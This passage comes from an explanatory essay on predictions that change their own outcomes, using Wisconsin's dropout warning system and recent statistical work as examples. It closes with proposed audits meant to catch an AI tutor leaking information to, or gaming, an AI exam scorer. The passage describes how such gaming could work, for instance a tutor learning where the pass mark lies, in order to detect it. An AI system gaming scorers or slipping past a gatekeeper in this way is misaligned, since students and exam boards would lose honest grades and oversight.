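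The researchers tested the method on American census data with invented effects, so they knew the right answer. The second model found the effects when one of the three conditions held. When none did, including the prediction as an input produced larger errors than leaving it out. The method also assumes that people don't game the score or otherwise change their features in response to it, and that one person's score doesn't affect anyone else.

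These checks require saved predictions, which few datasets include. A school's log of scores and help should therefore also include the model's version and how long the help lasted.

Even complete records can't show the result of something nobody tried. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that rules out a form of life support for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the equipment improves enough to save some of them, nobody will notice, because those patients never receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that acting on a forecast can hinder learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which reduces the bias but leaves less data to learn from.

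### The Wisconsin dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023. Each year the state forecast every middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student's risk low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 students.

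The system ranked students well. About 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. But its predicted probabilities of graduating were consistently too low. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the predictions were around 35% for White students and 60% for other students. A school that helped students in order of predicted risk would therefore have helped White students before others with the same actual risk.

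Perdomo and colleagues regard the forecasts' overall pessimism as harmless because schools mainly use the ranking. Effective help would also make forecasts look too pessimistic, but it probably explains little of the pessimism here, because the gap between 0.35 and 0.8 is far larger than any effect the researchers found.

Comparing students just above and just below each cut-off gives an estimate of the labels' effect. A student got the high-risk label if her forecast plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785, so which side of the line a borderline student fell on was nearly a matter of chance. Among 1,888 students very close to that line, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label (95% interval −2 to 11.6). The moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (interval −2.7 to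 7.1).

These figures are consistent with either a useful effect or no effect. The estimate for the high-risk label also halves, to 2.4 points, when the comparison includes students twice as far from the cut-off. So the jump in graduation that Farina and Perdomo describe at Wisconsin's cut-offs may not exist. The comparison at the high-risk cut-off could use fewer than 1% of the students in the evaluation's enormous dataset. It would have needed about four times as many to have a good chance of detecting a 4.8-point effect.

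The researchers also found that adding the state's forecasts and labels as inputs did not make a model of graduation more accurate. The squared error was 0.052 either way. However, this test could have missed a real effect of the scores. Each year's forecasts depended only on information that the model already had, and the only variation came from annual retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues accept may not have been random enough.

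According to Liu and colleagues, the state also didn't tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically collect data on the help that followed. That data would have been the most useful record, because without it, if the true effect was close to zero, nobody can tell whether the help failed or students never got any.

Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues compared a model that used all the available data about each student with one that used only facts about the school and district. Among the 11% of students with the worst forecasts, the graduation rate was 61% for the full model and 68% for the simpler one. Help that raises graduation rates by a few points would do about as much good in either group, and with the simpler model no child would need a personal risk label. But the simpler model would miss struggling students in good schools.

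### Learning from people the model has changed

A system that helps more people may learn less about the people it scores next. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied models whose predictions people react to. They proved limits on how much worse such a model can do on a population than on the sample it learned from. These limits become looser as more of the sample reacts.

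Their illustration uses records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a prediction because they had no record of real predictions. They could then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the model's loss on the population would be at most 0.30 higher than on the sample. The 3% who changed accounted for 0.29 of that, and the limited sample size for only 0.01. Forecasting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69, so 0.30 is a large allowance, but it is a worst case and the actual difference could be much smaller.

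In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the predictions and everyone else defies them. An AI tutor might therefore forecast very well in a pilot school where students trust it, then do badly elsewhere. Rodemann and colleagues advise keeping the original model, from before anyone reacted to its predictions, and using later samples to estimate how many people will react. This gives the strongest guarantee, but not necessarily the most accurate model. The proofs also don't cover ordinary neural networks.

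With retraining, an error in one year's model also affects the next year's data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate margins of error that allow for this. In the earlier example, the class passes at a rate of 0.3 + 0.5θ when the tutor announces θ. If the tutor retrains on 100 students each year, half of any error in last year's forecast carries over into this year's pass rate. In the long run, the variance of the forecast is 1/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33, times the variance estimated from one year's sample. An ordinary 95% interval then contains the stable forecast only about 91% of the time. If the pass rate were 0.06 + 0.9θ, the interval would contain it only about 61% of the time.

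To correct the interval, a developer has to know how strongly the data respond to the model. Gao and colleagues estimate this by making small, deliberate changes to the model in use. A school that wants reliable margins of error should therefore plan some variation in the model from the start, because its records may not contain enough afterwards.

### Checking the firewall

A score can predict well on average even when information is leaking from the adviser to the scorer. The four checks look for leaks and for coaching that exploits the scorer. Like the five questions about each score, they are a synthesis, and nobody has tested them as a set. Whoever runs them should gain nothing from the results and should choose the samples without telling the companies involved.

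#### Blind re-scoring

The exam board draws a random sample of answers that the scorer has already marked. It removes the names, the marks and any sign of who used the tutor, then has independent examiners mark the answers again. Some disagreement with the scorer's marks is normal, but disagreement that depends on whether the student used the tutor counts as a failure.

For example, the scorer might give 1 mark more than the examiners to students who didn't use the tutor, and 4 marks more to those who did. The board can correct the 1 mark by making the scorer stricter with everyone. The extra 3 marks suggest a leak, or a scorer that favours the tutor's style. If each group has 200 answers and the disagreements have a standard deviation of 10 marks, a gap of 3 would be three times its standard error. Re-scoring by examiners won't detect a memorised paragraph that impresses them too.

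#### Surprise back-checks

The Gujarat back-checks repeated the measurement, and a school can do the same. A week or two after the exam, an outside examiner gives a random sample of students a short new test on the same material. The exam scores fail this check if students who used the tutor drop much more than the others. If their average falls from 70 on the exam to 55 on the new test, while other students' average falls from 70 to 67, the tutor has probably taught them more about passing that exam than about statistics.

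The board can check the software with pairs of fictional students. Both students in a pair submit identical exam answers, but one has an excellent tutoring history and the other a poor one. A consistent difference in their marks means that the history is reaching the scorer. The board needs many pairs because a fault may be rare. If a fault affects 2% of cases at random, 150 pairs give about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case.

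#### Comparing advised and unadvised people

If the tutor teaches well, students who used it should get higher marks than other students, so a gap isn't a failure by itself. The board needs a second measure that the tutor's company doesn't control, such as a national test. Suppose the tutor raises results on that test by 0.2 standard deviations but raises the scorer's marks by 0.5. The difference of 0.3 needs an explanation, which could be a leak, gaming, or a topic that only the exam covers.

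Students who choose to use a tutor may already be more ambitious than the rest, so the comparison is much stronger if a lottery decides who gets the tutor first and who gets it later. The board should also check how the scores are distributed. If advised students cluster just above the pass mark and others don't, the tutor may have learned where the mark is.

#### Logs of every crossing

The gatekeeper's log should record what passed between the adviser and the scorer, when, and under which rule and version of the rules. The board can compare the log with the table of permitted flows. A forbidden transfer is an obvious failure, but a rise in permitted transfers is also a warning sign, for example if the scorer once requested one yes-or-no answer about each student and now requests twenty.

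A log with no blocked requests may mean that everyone followed the rules or that the gatekeeper has stopped working. The board can tell which by sending a forbidden request every week and checking that the gatekeeper blocks and records it. It should also check that each mark in the score store matches one answer that the gatekeeper sent to the scorer, because an unmatched mark means that something bypassed the gatekeeper.

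Logs have to cover development as well as daily use. If a company trains its scorer on tutoring transcripts, the gatekeeper will never see the transfer. So when re-scoring shows a bias towards tutored students but the daily log shows no problem, the board should ask what data trained the scorer, whether it shares a model with the tutor, and who chose the current version. Until it has answers, it should hold back the affected grades and have human examiners mark those papers.
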